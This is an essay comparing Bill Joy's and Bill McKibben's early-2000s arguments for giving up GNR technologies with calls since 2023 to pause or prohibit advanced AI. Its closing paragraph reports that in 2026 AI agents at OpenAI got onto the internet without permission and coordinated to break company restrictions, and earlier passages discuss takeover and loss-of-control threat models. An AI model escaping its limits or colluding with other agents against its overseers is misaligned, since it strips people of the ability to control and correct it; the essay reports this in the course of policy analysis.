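# Bill McKibben's case for giving up AI, compared with later calls to pause or stop it

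## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000

Bill McKibben is an American environmental writer who was one of the first to warn general readers about global warming. In his book *Enough* (2003), he asked people to stop short of human genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology because he thought these would drain life of meaning even if they worked safely. Since 2023, many scientists and campaigners have asked for a pause or a ban on the most capable AI, but mostly because they think it may kill or disempower people on a vast scale. The computer scientist Bill Joy made a similar demand before any of them, in 2000.

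Joy was an unlikely person to call for relinquishment. He had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and contributed to the programming language Java. He was Sun's chief scientist when he published a long essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine that had promoted digital technology for most of a decade. Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay for the *New York Times*, noted that such warnings had until then usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

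The essay deals with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which Joy included artificial intelligence. He abbreviated the three as GNR.

### Why GNR seemed worse than the bomb

The one merit Joy saw in twentieth-century weapons was that few people could make them. They often required large-scale activity such as uranium processing, or knowledge and facilities that were hard to obtain, he wrote in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), the text of a short talk from October 1999 that he later expanded into the essay. GNR would need no rare materials or large plants. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. Joy attributed this to computers. He expected that by about 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he saw genetics and nanotechnology becoming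 work done on a computer. As they did, he told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, the barrier to entry would fall and eventually disappear.

The second property is self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but a flu virus takes over part of a body and copies itself, and whoever released it can no longer control it. Joy saw the same pattern in an engineered plague that kills selectively, in a nanomachine that copies itself until it smothers the living world (the "gray goo" problem), and in a robot able to build improved versions of itself.

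The argument depends on the technology being both self-copying and widely available. If only a few governments could make a self-copying pathogen, they could guard it roughly as they guard plutonium. If anyone could make a weapon that did not copy itself, the harm from each one would stay local. With both properties, a single person can do damage on the scale of a war. In an interview that April, Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), Joy added other differences from nuclear technology. Among them were that nobody can call back a pathogen once it is loose, and that private companies with fortunes at stake were developing GNR, whereas the military had developed the bomb.

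Robotics fits this scheme less well than the other two fields. Joy described the danger there as superintelligent machines competing with people for resources, which doesn't require a malicious individual. He also wavered over whom to fear. He told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies and wanted to keep the tools away from "crazy people", but he told Walker that he worried less about megalomaniacs than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen. Restricting access to a technology can address the first worry, while the second is a reason not to develop it at all.

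The essay cites two other people's estimates of how likely the worst case was. The philosopher John Leslie, who had written a book on human extinction, put the risk at 30 percent or more. The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil, a well-known optimist, thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Both are personal judgements, and Joy did not present them as anything firmer. In the 1999 talk he had also used Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument", which Leslie developed. Roughly, it says that if humanity had a vast future, nearly all people would live later than we do, so finding ourselves this early is some evidence that the future is short. Joy called the argument controversial and used it only to support a suspicion that the present is unusually dangerous.

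Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", the machines behind the gray goo scenario, was quite likely within twenty years, but more than twenty-six years later nobody has built one. John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid doubted his forecast at the time, noting in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that no one had laid out a detailed route from simulation to working device. But they were just as confident that machines would lack significant learning or common sense for a long time, and on that point Joy's expectation has held up much better than theirs.

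### What people would give up, and who would check

Joy called his remedy relinquishment, meaning a decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. He described it as the only realistic alternative he could see. He was explicit that it meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but much less explicit about which kinds. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes his statement that if people could agree "as a species" on what they wanted and where they were headed, they might then understand what they could and should relinquish. When Salon pressed him, Joy said that people's actions, the information or the tools would have to be restricted. He suggested unpublished patents, which would let a company study a virus and keep its rights without giving everyone the recipe, but he immediately conceded that enforcing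 secret patents sounded like Kafka.

Joy cited two precedents, the atomic bomb as a warning and biological weapons as a reason for hope. Physicists built the bomb, and an arms race followed. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discussed arms control, began in 1957, which Joy reckoned was about fifteen years too late. He feared an arms race in GNR above almost everything else, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. The United States gave up developing biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for other countries. Joy thought it did so because such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that invents them is arming its enemies. International conventions against biological and then chemical weapons followed.

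The second precedent supports a weaker conclusion than Joy wanted. The United States gave up one use of microbiology, but other work in the field continued, in many of the same laboratories and with the same methods. The 1972 convention also did not stop the Soviet Union, which had joined it, from running a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards.

Joy knew that compliance would be hard to check. The essay proposes inspections modelled on those for biological weapons treaties but on a far larger scale, extending to commercial laboratories, and Joy admitted that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their secrets. Scientists and engineers would also have to take something like the Hippocratic oath, refuse work that might lead to mass destruction, and report colleagues who continued it, even if they suffered greatly for doing so. Joy was following Hans Bethe, a physicist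 who had worked on the atomic bomb and who in 1995 asked scientists to stop all work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy applied the rule to his own work on making software more reliable. He thought this work harmless because reliability is needed for defence but not for attack, but wrote that he would be obliged to stop if he came to believe otherwise.

In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) raised several objections to the oath. Many scientists would decline to take it because they do not share Joy's forecast, governments would not let their scientists honour it because computing is valuable to defence, and private industry would pay people to break it. The hardest objection to answer is that even a scientist who meant to keep the oath could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI. McGinnis also argued that inspectors have a better chance with nuclear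 weapons than with AI, because a bomb takes heavy infrastructure and AI research "can be done in a garage". Joy had started from the same premise, but McGinnis used it to argue against Joy's remedy. That premise no longer holds for the most capable systems, which companies train in very large data centres full of specialised chips.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed with most of Joy's diagnosis but disagreed about the remedy. His forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, and he often defended Joy against critics who thought such technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that people should relinquish something, but he favored fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous applications and continuing to develop the field. Nanotechnologists might agree, for instance, never to build a device that can replicate in a natural environment. Or they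 might build only devices that carry no copying instructions and have to fetch them from a secure central server, so that whoever runs the server can stop the copying.

Kurzweil had two main arguments against giving up whole fields. The first was that nanotechnology is where miniaturisation leads in hundreds of separate industries, so a government could not cancel it as it could a single project. Stopping it would mean stopping nearly all technology, which Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of Congress would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario" (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*). Second, he argued that an incomplete ban would drive development underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave the expertise with terrorists and other people least fit to have it. Law-abiding people would lack the knowledge they needed for a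 defence, and cancer patients would lose their treatments. The philosopher Max More went further in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), likening partial relinquishment to unilateral disarmament.

In the same testimony, Kurzweil named McKibben alongside Joy as someone who wanted to give up too much. He ranked his opponents by how much technology they would abandon, with Theodore Kaczynski, the anti-technology bomber, at the far end. This ranking places McKibben and Joy close together but leaves out why each of them wanted to stop.

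Kurzweil took comfort from computer viruses, which do far less than a tenth of one percent as much harm as computers and networks do good, because defences have developed alongside the attacks. Joy fairly replied, in effect, that a defence against self-copying weapons has to be perfect. It must stop every virus, including those nobody has seen yet, while the attacker needs to succeed only once, and he told Walker flatly that such a defence was impossible. The comparison with software also makes defence look easier than it is, since one can wipe and restore an infected computer. Kurzweil conceded part of this. He told Congress that a determined opponent could defeat each of the safeguards he listed, and in a letter among the *Responses to Joy in Wired* he wrote that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem and would only buy time to build defences.

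Kurzweil and Joy differed less on liberty than the word "totalitarian" suggests. Kurzweil's own proposals included regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, and Joy said openly that individuals cannot be free to use anything so powerful. There is also evidence that societies can slow a technology without a dictatorship. Brown and Duguid recalled that in the 1950s people expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protest, regulation, accidents and treaties then drastically slowed nuclear power. By 2000, consumer boycotts were doing something similar to genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid meant this as a criticism of Joy, who in their view saw only the technology and none of the social forces around it, but it counts at least as much against Kurzweil's claim of inevitability. It gives Joy only limited support, because a reactor is large and easy to find, and his whole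 case was that GNR would be neither.

Joy never found a good reply to the underground argument. When *Wired* asked about the book that was to follow the essay, he said he had written a second, prescriptive manuscript but was holding it back because its prescriptions did not satisfy him (*Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, 2003). He later supported a narrower form of relinquishment. In 2005 the US government put the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed some 50 million people, on a public database. Joy and his old opponent Kurzweil objected in a joint article. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) called the publication extremely foolish, proposed that only scientists with suitable security assurances should see the complete sequence, and asked for a new Manhattan Project on defences against viruses. Joy was now applying Kurzweil's idea of fine-grained relinquishment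 to a specific piece of knowledge, and Kurzweil had accepted that some knowledge should stay out of public view. By 2006, according to *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), Joy's message was to limit access to whatever could give malign individuals unprecedented power.

### Survival first, happiness second

Most of what Joy wrote and said in 2000 suggests that his motive was survival. He cited extinction estimates to show what was at stake, and his weapons precedents concerned mass death. Asked whether a technological species could expect to outlive its own inventions, he told Markoff that it was possible with additional care, and that "survival won't come for free". In More's reading, too, Joy seemed to value safety, stability and caution above all, and More objected on principle that mere survival was "ethically and spiritually inadequate".

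That reading leaves out Joy's briefer discussion of happiness and human values. Near the end of the essay, he cites the Dalai Lama, who had written that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. He also cites an old Greek idea that happiness is the use of one's powers in a life that gives them scope. Joy concluded that people will need meaningful challenges and should look for them outside perpetual economic growth. The 1999 talk is even closer to McKibben's subject. Joy said there that GNR forces people to decide what they want to become, and that science cannot settle this for them; the choice should come from "our spiritual, artistic, and ethical values". He also told Walker that silicon successors would not be human for long if left to evolve.

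Joy would have had very little reason to demand relinquishment if GNR were safe. He welcomed the prospect of manipulating human genes to prevent and cure disease, had no objection in principle to much longer lives, and spoke of "tens of thousands of good things" that these fields could do. He objected that nobody had dealt with the downsides. The 2023 open letter for a pause, and other calls to halt AI because it may kill people or escape human control, therefore share Joy's reasoning, whether or not the people who made them had read him.

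## McKibben's argument in Enough, 2003 to 2006

Joy's essay both inspired and alarmed McKibben, whose *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* came out in April 2003. The book covers the same three technologies and repeats some of Joy's warnings, including the one about gray goo, but McKibben's main worry was what it would mean to be human once people started using the technologies. In an interview that April with Seven Days, a Vermont weekly, he said this interested him more than how they might physically overwhelm people.

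### Meaning from effort

McKibben argues that people get meaning from effort, and that effort needs limits to push against. He says the aim of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) is to remove those limits, so their success would remove the meaning too, even if nobody came to any harm.

McKibben began his argument with his own running. *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, a newspaper extract from the book, describes an Ottawa marathon that he was trying to finish in three hours and twenty minutes, which he knew was about the best he could hope for (McKibben, 2003). By mile 23 the race had become more a test of will than of body. *The End of Genetic Innocence*, James McWilliams's review in the Texas Observer, gives McKibben's time as 3:19:46 and quotes the thought experiment he built on the race, in which his parents had bought him genes that pumped out extra red blood cells. If he had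 then felt strong at mile 23, he could not have told whether to credit his training and character or the upgrade.

The book gives similar examples for other traits. A mother who plays the piano wants her daughter to play better still, so she buys the genes for it. In a passage quoted in *Me and My Double Helixes* (Talbott, 2003), the daughter can then never be sure whether her devotion or her "catalogue proteins" move her fingers. A minister's son with engineered piety is worse off. If he doubts his faith, he will suspect brainwashing, and if he never doubts it, he is "for all intents and purposes, a robot". McKibben's most developed example in *Enough* is a sixteen-year-old girl who is happy and doesn't know why. She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome may be raising her serotonin. If her parents also bought her intelligence, she can't be sure that even her questions are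 her own.

All these cases concern a person's sense of self, which McKibben emphasised for a historical reason. He argued that earlier technology had already stripped away the church, the village, the family and the natural world as sources of meaning. In his account, the car loosened people's ties to their communities, and television isolated them from their neighbours. He called germline engineering (changing genes so that the change is inherited) "one liberation too many" because it would also dissolve the individual, the only source of meaning left.

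*More Than Enough*, McKibben's essay in the May 2003 issue of the *Ecologist*, leaves genes out. He assumes that nanotechnology does everything its supporters hope for and that they also find safeguards to control it. He calls this both the best case and the worst case. People could feed dirt into a machine and get a steak out. All earlier revolutions, including the industrial one, had found new ways to do the work of survival, but this one would abolish the work. McKibben contrasts this with the life of a neighbour who grows organic potatoes and spends the year working out when to plant, water and pick. The neighbour isn't rich but is "powerfully engaged", and a machine that can copy a potato atom by atom would make everything he knows unnecessary.

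Here McKibben grants the safety that Joy had thought impossible and still rejects the technology, so the essay isolates his argument about meaning better than the book's chapters on genes do. He also makes a different claim. The engineered runner still has to run, but nobody can say whose achievement it is. The potato farmer's problem is that nobody needs his work any more, though it is clearly his own. This second worry applies to AI far more easily, since a machine can make a person's skill redundant without anyone altering that person's genes.

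### Would people run out of challenges?

McKibben's favourite example, running, weakens this second claim. "No one needs to run in the twenty-first century," he wrote. If a race that served no practical purpose could show him who he was, then people could still find meaning without necessary work. McKibben half concedes this in the *Ecologist* essay, where he says that people sometimes have to manufacture meaning by running marathons, but he takes this as a sign that meaning is already in short supply.

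The science writer Ronald Bailey raised a similar objection about enhancement in *Enough Already*, his review of the book for Reason. He argued that climbers use ropes and pitons without feeling cheated, and that a climber with a stronger body would look for harder rock. That seems right but incomplete, because McKibben's assembler is more like a lift to the summit than a rope, which still leaves the climber to do the climbing. The *Ecologist* essay quotes one enthusiast's ideas for hobbies in a nanotechnological age, such as cloth that sounds a gentle alarm when a needleworker misplaces a stitch. Each idea removes a little more of the skill the hobbyist used to need.

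Two decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the problem, *Deep Utopia* (2024). Bostrom distinguishes a world in which nobody needs a job from a more extreme one in which machines are also better at what people do outside work, such as bringing up children or keeping fit. He suggests that even in the more extreme world, people could adopt artificial purposes, as players do in a game, and some tasks would still require a particular person because somebody else wants that person to do them. This is a good answer for the marathon runner, who already has an artificial purpose, but it helps less with the farmer, who could still grow potatoes though nobody would depend on him for food. McKibben never separated the satisfaction of using a skill from the satisfaction of being needed, and only the second is clearly at risk.

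He may also have put too much weight on effort. Salon (2003) called his outlook "somewhat Type-A", and he did not always hold to it. In a passage reproduced in Synthetic Zero's *@billmckibben vs the Cult of the Singularity*, he mocks the idea of immortals who spend eternity asking where the universe came from. He prefers questions like how someone is feeling, whether they could use a hand, and whether they could ever love him. No amount of technology would make the first and third questions obsolete, but the second might become so if nobody ever needed help.

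### Do engineered genes make a robot?

Stephen Talbott, who edited the newsletter *NetFuture*, disliked germline engineering as much as McKibben did, but thought McKibben's argument against it defeated itself. If parents can program a child by changing its genes, then the child was already programmable, and chance would have programmed it if the parents had done nothing. McKibben writes that an engineered child cannot rebel against the production of a protein. Talbott answers that nobody else can either. Parents also shape a child's body through diet, exercise and neglect, and nobody concludes that the child's life is meaningless.

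Other reviewers with different politics made a similar complaint. Jim Holt, reviewing the book for *Slate*, found it naive about genetic determinism (summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *My Son, the Robot*, 2003). Bailey pointed to identical twins, whose intelligence, personality and weight correlate at only 60 to 70 percent. McKibben's own figure was that heredity accounts for half or more of the variation in human intelligence. The two figures are compatible, and neither shows that a gene determines what a person will do. Chessa (2004), reviewing *Enough* for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, added that people already know their genes shape them and don't seem to suffer much from knowing it.

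This refutes the robot comparison but does less damage to the example of the sixteen-year-old girl, because her doubts don't require genes to determine anything. She can have them just from knowing that her parents paid a company to make her happier. Chessa comes close to giving McKibben's best reply, which is that parents who design a child are responsible for the result in a way that parents who leave it to chance are not, and that their expectations may weigh on the child. Talbott offers another version, borrowing C. S. Lewis's phrase about making later generations the patients of our power. On that view, engineering wrongs the child even though it leaves the child's self intact.

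Bailey replied that nobody consents to the genes they are born with, and that no child will resent losing the ones for early Alzheimer's disease. This is convincing for diseases, but much less so for piety or piano playing, where the parents are choosing between lives that the child might reasonably want to choose between. This leaves McKibben with an objection to one person planning another's character, which is narrower than the claim that engineering would empty human life of meaning. Whether engineered children would feel as he predicted is a psychological question, and McKibben had only imagined cases as evidence.

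### What he would stop and what he would keep

McKibben accepted existing technology, and according to The Nation's *Germline Warfare*, he would keep both antibiotics and computers. He also accepted somatic gene therapy, which affects only the patient being treated, and screening embryos for genetic disease, though he admitted that the line between a disease and an unwelcome trait is murky. Margaret Atwood, who praised the book in The New York Review of Books, added plastic surgery, hormones and vitamin pills to the list of what he thought was enough. He opposed germline engineering, advanced nanotechnology and the robots that some of their designers expected to replace people.

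Most of the book is about genes. Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for McKibben Introduction, Chapters 1 and 2*, a course handout, places the material on robots and AI at pages 68 to 78, in the second chapter. Those pages cover the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov's fear of the computer Deep Blue. By page 80 McKibben has moved on to nanotechnology. The book's focus on genes makes its proposal harder to apply to AI. A law against germline engineering can forbid heritable genetic changes, but no equally clear line separates the computers McKibben would keep from the machines he would refuse.

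His "enough" also has to satisfy people who are ill or poor. Atwood distinguished the "more" that the starving Oliver Twist asks for from the "more" that a film gangster wants when he already has plenty, and McKibben meant to refuse only the second kind. He wrote that present powers or the steady progress of ordinary medicine could cure the sick and feed the hungry. He considered the case of a childhood friend, Kathy, who had died of cystic fibrosis, and still decided against germline engineering, because he feared that people who began by repairing lungs would go on to regulate tempers. Conventional drugs have since greatly improved the health of most cystic fibrosis patients without changing anyone's germline, which supports his view on that disease. But one case can't show that ordinary medicine will always be enough, and someone with a disease it can't treat will find an appeal to meaning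 hard to hear.

After a speech, the reviewer for The Nation put a more radical version to him, asking whether people might re-engineer the species to make it less cruel and destructive. McKibben granted that the idea could tempt anyone who had worked on war or the environment. But he found humans a "sweet, interesting, intriguing species" with plenty of room to improve within their biological limits. His reply expresses affection for people as they are, but contains no argument for someone who doesn't share it.

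### Is enough possible?

Chessa saw no new philosophy in *Enough*, and Holt also thought the book unoriginal. Chessa found the fourth chapter less familiar. In it, McKibben uses three main precedents to try to show that a society can turn down a technology it could have.

In the early fifteenth century the Chinese admiral Zheng He led at least seven voyages, reaching as far as Arabia and Somalia, with about 300 huge ships and nearly 30,000 men. As McKibben tells it, the emperors then burned the fleet, destroyed the records and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. In the seventeenth century Japan's rulers outlawed firearms, and the ban lasted about two hundred years. McKibben explains that the samurai thought guns crude because any peasant could use one. The Amish in the United States today consider each new technology and reject those they think would harm their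 community, such as tractors and home telephones.

The first two examples were easy for Bailey to criticize. Emperors and warlords made those decisions to protect their own power, and the peasants had no say, so they were poor models for McKibben, who wanted democracies to choose restraint. Both decisions also held only while no stronger outsider interfered, as American warships did in Japan in 1853. A country that gave up a militarily useful technology on its own would run the same risk.

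The Amish are a better example, because they decide for themselves and members can leave. Bailey thought they proved the opposite of McKibben's point, since they refuse technology without stopping anyone else from using it. However, individual refusal is a poor substitute for a common rule when other people's choices affect those who refuse. An Amish family can do without a telephone whatever its neighbours do, but parents who declined to engineer their child's memory would be sending that child to compete with classmates whose memories had been engineered. McKibben expected this pressure to turn enhancement into an arms race.

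Atwood also lists the atomic bomb among McKibben's examples. It is his weakest, because nearly all the countries that built atomic bombs have kept them and have only refrained from using them in war since 1945.

McKibben admitted that the comparisons were a stretch, but he thought his own generation had one advantage over the Chinese, Japanese and Amish: "the technologies don't yet exist", so nobody would have to burn a fleet. This is politically sound, because an industry that doesn't exist has no employees or customers to defend it. But it also means that the best time to stop is before anyone can be sure the technologies will ever exist, which left him open to the complaint that he was worrying about fantasies. McWilliams thought he was most vulnerable here and cited a letter to *Harper's* which said the science was very far from what McKibben described. The Nation's reviewer, who was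 on his side, found elementary mistakes in his account of genetics. McKibben answered that only "a thin tissue of ethical guidelines" was holding scientists back.

Each side was partly right. Germline engineering arrived in 2018, fifteen years after the book, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Parents still cannot order a child with chosen intelligence or musical talent, because thousands of genes each contribute slightly to such traits.

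McKibben wanted politics to settle the matter. He did not want to leave it to scientists, and he thought doctors and bioethicists no better qualified. He told Seven Days that if people thought it over and chose democratically to have engineered children, he would consider it "the worst idea there ever was" but would live with it. It saddened him that this might happen without any decision. Bailey replied that birth, disease and death are personal questions that voters should not decide. The Nation reports that the geneticist Eric Lander had suggested something close to McKibben's position, an absolute ban on germline therapy that society would have to repeal if it ever wanted to go ahead. Such a ban places the burden of argument on the people who want the change, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that the technology will always be wrong.

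McKibben said less about the companies that stood to profit. McWilliams noted that all three precedents come from outside capitalism and asked whether corporate America would forgo profit to do what was right. McKibben's appeal to individual conscience does not answer this objection, and a ban like Lander's would still have to overcome opposition from the same companies.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who favoured regulating AI, objected bluntly in an email of May 2006, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006). He wrote that McKibben wanted a total ban on all the radical new technologies. He thought this would be shameful, given how much good they could do, and politically impossible, because every government would have to agree. He was too pessimistic about germline engineering. A Council of Europe convention of 1997 already forbade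 changes meant to pass to descendants, and many European countries have ratified it. But governments and companies had far stronger reasons to want AI than engineered babies, from which few expected to gain much power or money. None of McKibben's precedents involves rival states jointly giving up something so useful.

### The Singularity Summit of 2006

Hibbard wrote three days before a public meeting at Stanford University on the "Singularity", the hypothetical creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates. The organisers included the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group that wanted to ensure such an AI would be beneficial. Kurzweil gave the keynote. The press release that Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* also lists Bostrom, McKibben and Eliezer Yudkowsky himself, then a research fellow at the institute. McKibben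 was to appear from Maine as a life-size 3D projection. More than 1,800 people filled the seats and another thousand were on the waiting list, according to a post in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*.

The talk titles in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* give an idea of how far apart the three men were. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks, and Yudkowsky on the human importance of the intelligence explosion. McKibben's title, "Being good enough", echoes the passage in his book where he asks people to look at the world they have and pronounce it good enough. A hostile blogger in the Fight Aging! roundup reports that McKibben aimed his remarks at "the immortalists", said that people should try to live instead of trying to live forever, and argued that humans were less happy than fifty years earlier. The blogger thought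 the first point was a platitude and the second confused correlation with cause. Another post in the roundup includes a complaint that the audience applauded loudest for the speakers with "the most reactionary views".

Hibbard was bothered that nobody on the programme seemed likely to speak for regulation. He thought Bostrom might, but knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of regulating intelligent machines. He wrote that Yudkowsky was very clear about both the dangers of AI and his "contempt for any regulation". According to Hibbard, the institute meant to build a friendly AI before anyone else, and that AI would take over the world before governments could react. This is an opponent's description, not Yudkowsky's own, as Hibbard disagreed with the institute and thought the plan very unlikely to work. Yudkowsky later called on governments to shut down the development of the most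 capable AI, but in May 2006 McKibben was the only speaker Hibbard described as wanting a prohibition.

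## Calls to pause or stop AI since 2023, and how they compare

In March 2023, nearly seventeen years after the Stanford summit, two calls to halt AI appeared about a week apart. The people behind them thought companies were building advanced AI before anyone knew how to control it, though they did not object to the technology itself. This risk argument has also motivated most later campaigns, some of which have included the meaning argument too.

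### A six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most research would continue, while the laboratories and outside experts agreed on safety rules. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would get competing companies to coordinate.

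The letter asks whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", a question much like one McKibben might ask. Even a perfectly safe AI could take someone's fulfilling job. But the letter's demands concern audits, liability, labels for AI output and oversight of large computing facilities. The demand closest to the question about work is for institutions to cope with economic disruption.

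No leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### An indefinite worldwide halt

Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. Authorities would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to bomb the cluster. He argued that developers couldn't learn from failure, as engineers normally do, because the first failure with a superhuman AI would kill everyone.

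In 2025 he made the same case in a book with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). The book's central claim, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, is that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. The book's website has a draft treaty with no end date, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 took. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-end AI chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in facilities open to international inspectors.

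A limit on computing power gives the treaty the clear line that McKibben's proposal lacked when applied to AI. But the limit is meant to track danger, which it does only roughly, and a model well below it could still make a translator's or an illustrator's skill redundant. The draft also allows exceptions, including for self-driving vehicles. Even if the limit were perfectly enforced, much of what McKibben feared could still happen.

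Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with him about how to use the time. They doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people want, but think smarter people might. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they call enhancing human intelligence the most promising of several options. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* has a section on germline engineering, which McKibben spent most of *Enough* opposing. Yudkowsky and Soares see enhancement as good in itself and expect modestly enhanced people to keep ordinary human emotions and motives.

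McKibben's best objection to germline engineering, that nobody should plan another person's character, is especially strong when a child is engineered in the hope that she will solve alignment. Parents who buy their daughter a talent for the piano presumably hope she will enjoy it, whereas this child's work is chosen for her before she is born. The objection doesn't apply to adults who edit their own brains, an idea the reading list also covers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who dislike enhancement can still join them in shutting down frontier AI, and argue about the rest once the danger has passed.

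### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The ban would not cover existing models or new ones below that level. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, religious leaders, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures, but no government had enacted the ban by early December 2026.

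The signatories had different reasons for signing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement demanded only adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense", according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, signed because he thought everyone might die. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he asked for a halt until the risks of that happening and of losing control over the future were very low.

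Under the public buy-in condition, an objection like McKibben's could keep the prohibition in force, since the public may refuse for any reason. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, voters might refuse it because they wanted their work to matter. McKibben wanted a similar procedure for germline engineering in 2003, and said he would live with a democratic decision he thought terrible. But the public might also accept superintelligence despite his objection, because people might welcome an easier life. The Statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, or whether one country's public can consent for the rest of the world.

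*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the Statement's prohibition almost word for word and adds a long list of other principles. At its launch in March, its backers included faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Its supporters say AI should not supplant "the foundational relationships that give life meaning", meaning family, friendship, faith communities and local ties. They also say it should not weaken its users or deprive children of experiences they need to grow.

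So the declaration combines the risk argument with a version of the meaning argument that differs from McKibben's. He counted church, village and family as already lost and defended individual effort, whereas the declaration's supporters think family and community are still worth protecting. A supplement by the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, is closer to his view and calls work "an essential element of human dignity". However, the declaration prohibits only superintelligence and a few dangerous designs. It addresses the threats to meaning with rules about how companies build and sell AI, so most of those threats are grounds for regulation rather than a halt.

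### Sanders's bills and the calls of September 2026

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, put some of these demands into a bill in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez planned a companion bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting jobs and sharing the industry's wealth. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and local people could refuse them. Congress would then have to end the moratorium explicitly. In the meantime, companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

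Sanders's reasons for the moratorium were just as mixed. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, he cited jobs, privacy, democracy and extinction. He also asked what it means for teenagers to form "friendships" with AI while growing lonelier, a worry about how people live even if AI never harms them physically. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor thought the bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate but reported that several towns and counties had already passed their own temporary bans.

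Sanders' second bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, relies much more on the risk argument. He announced it on 3 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites this as evidence that companies are losing control. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

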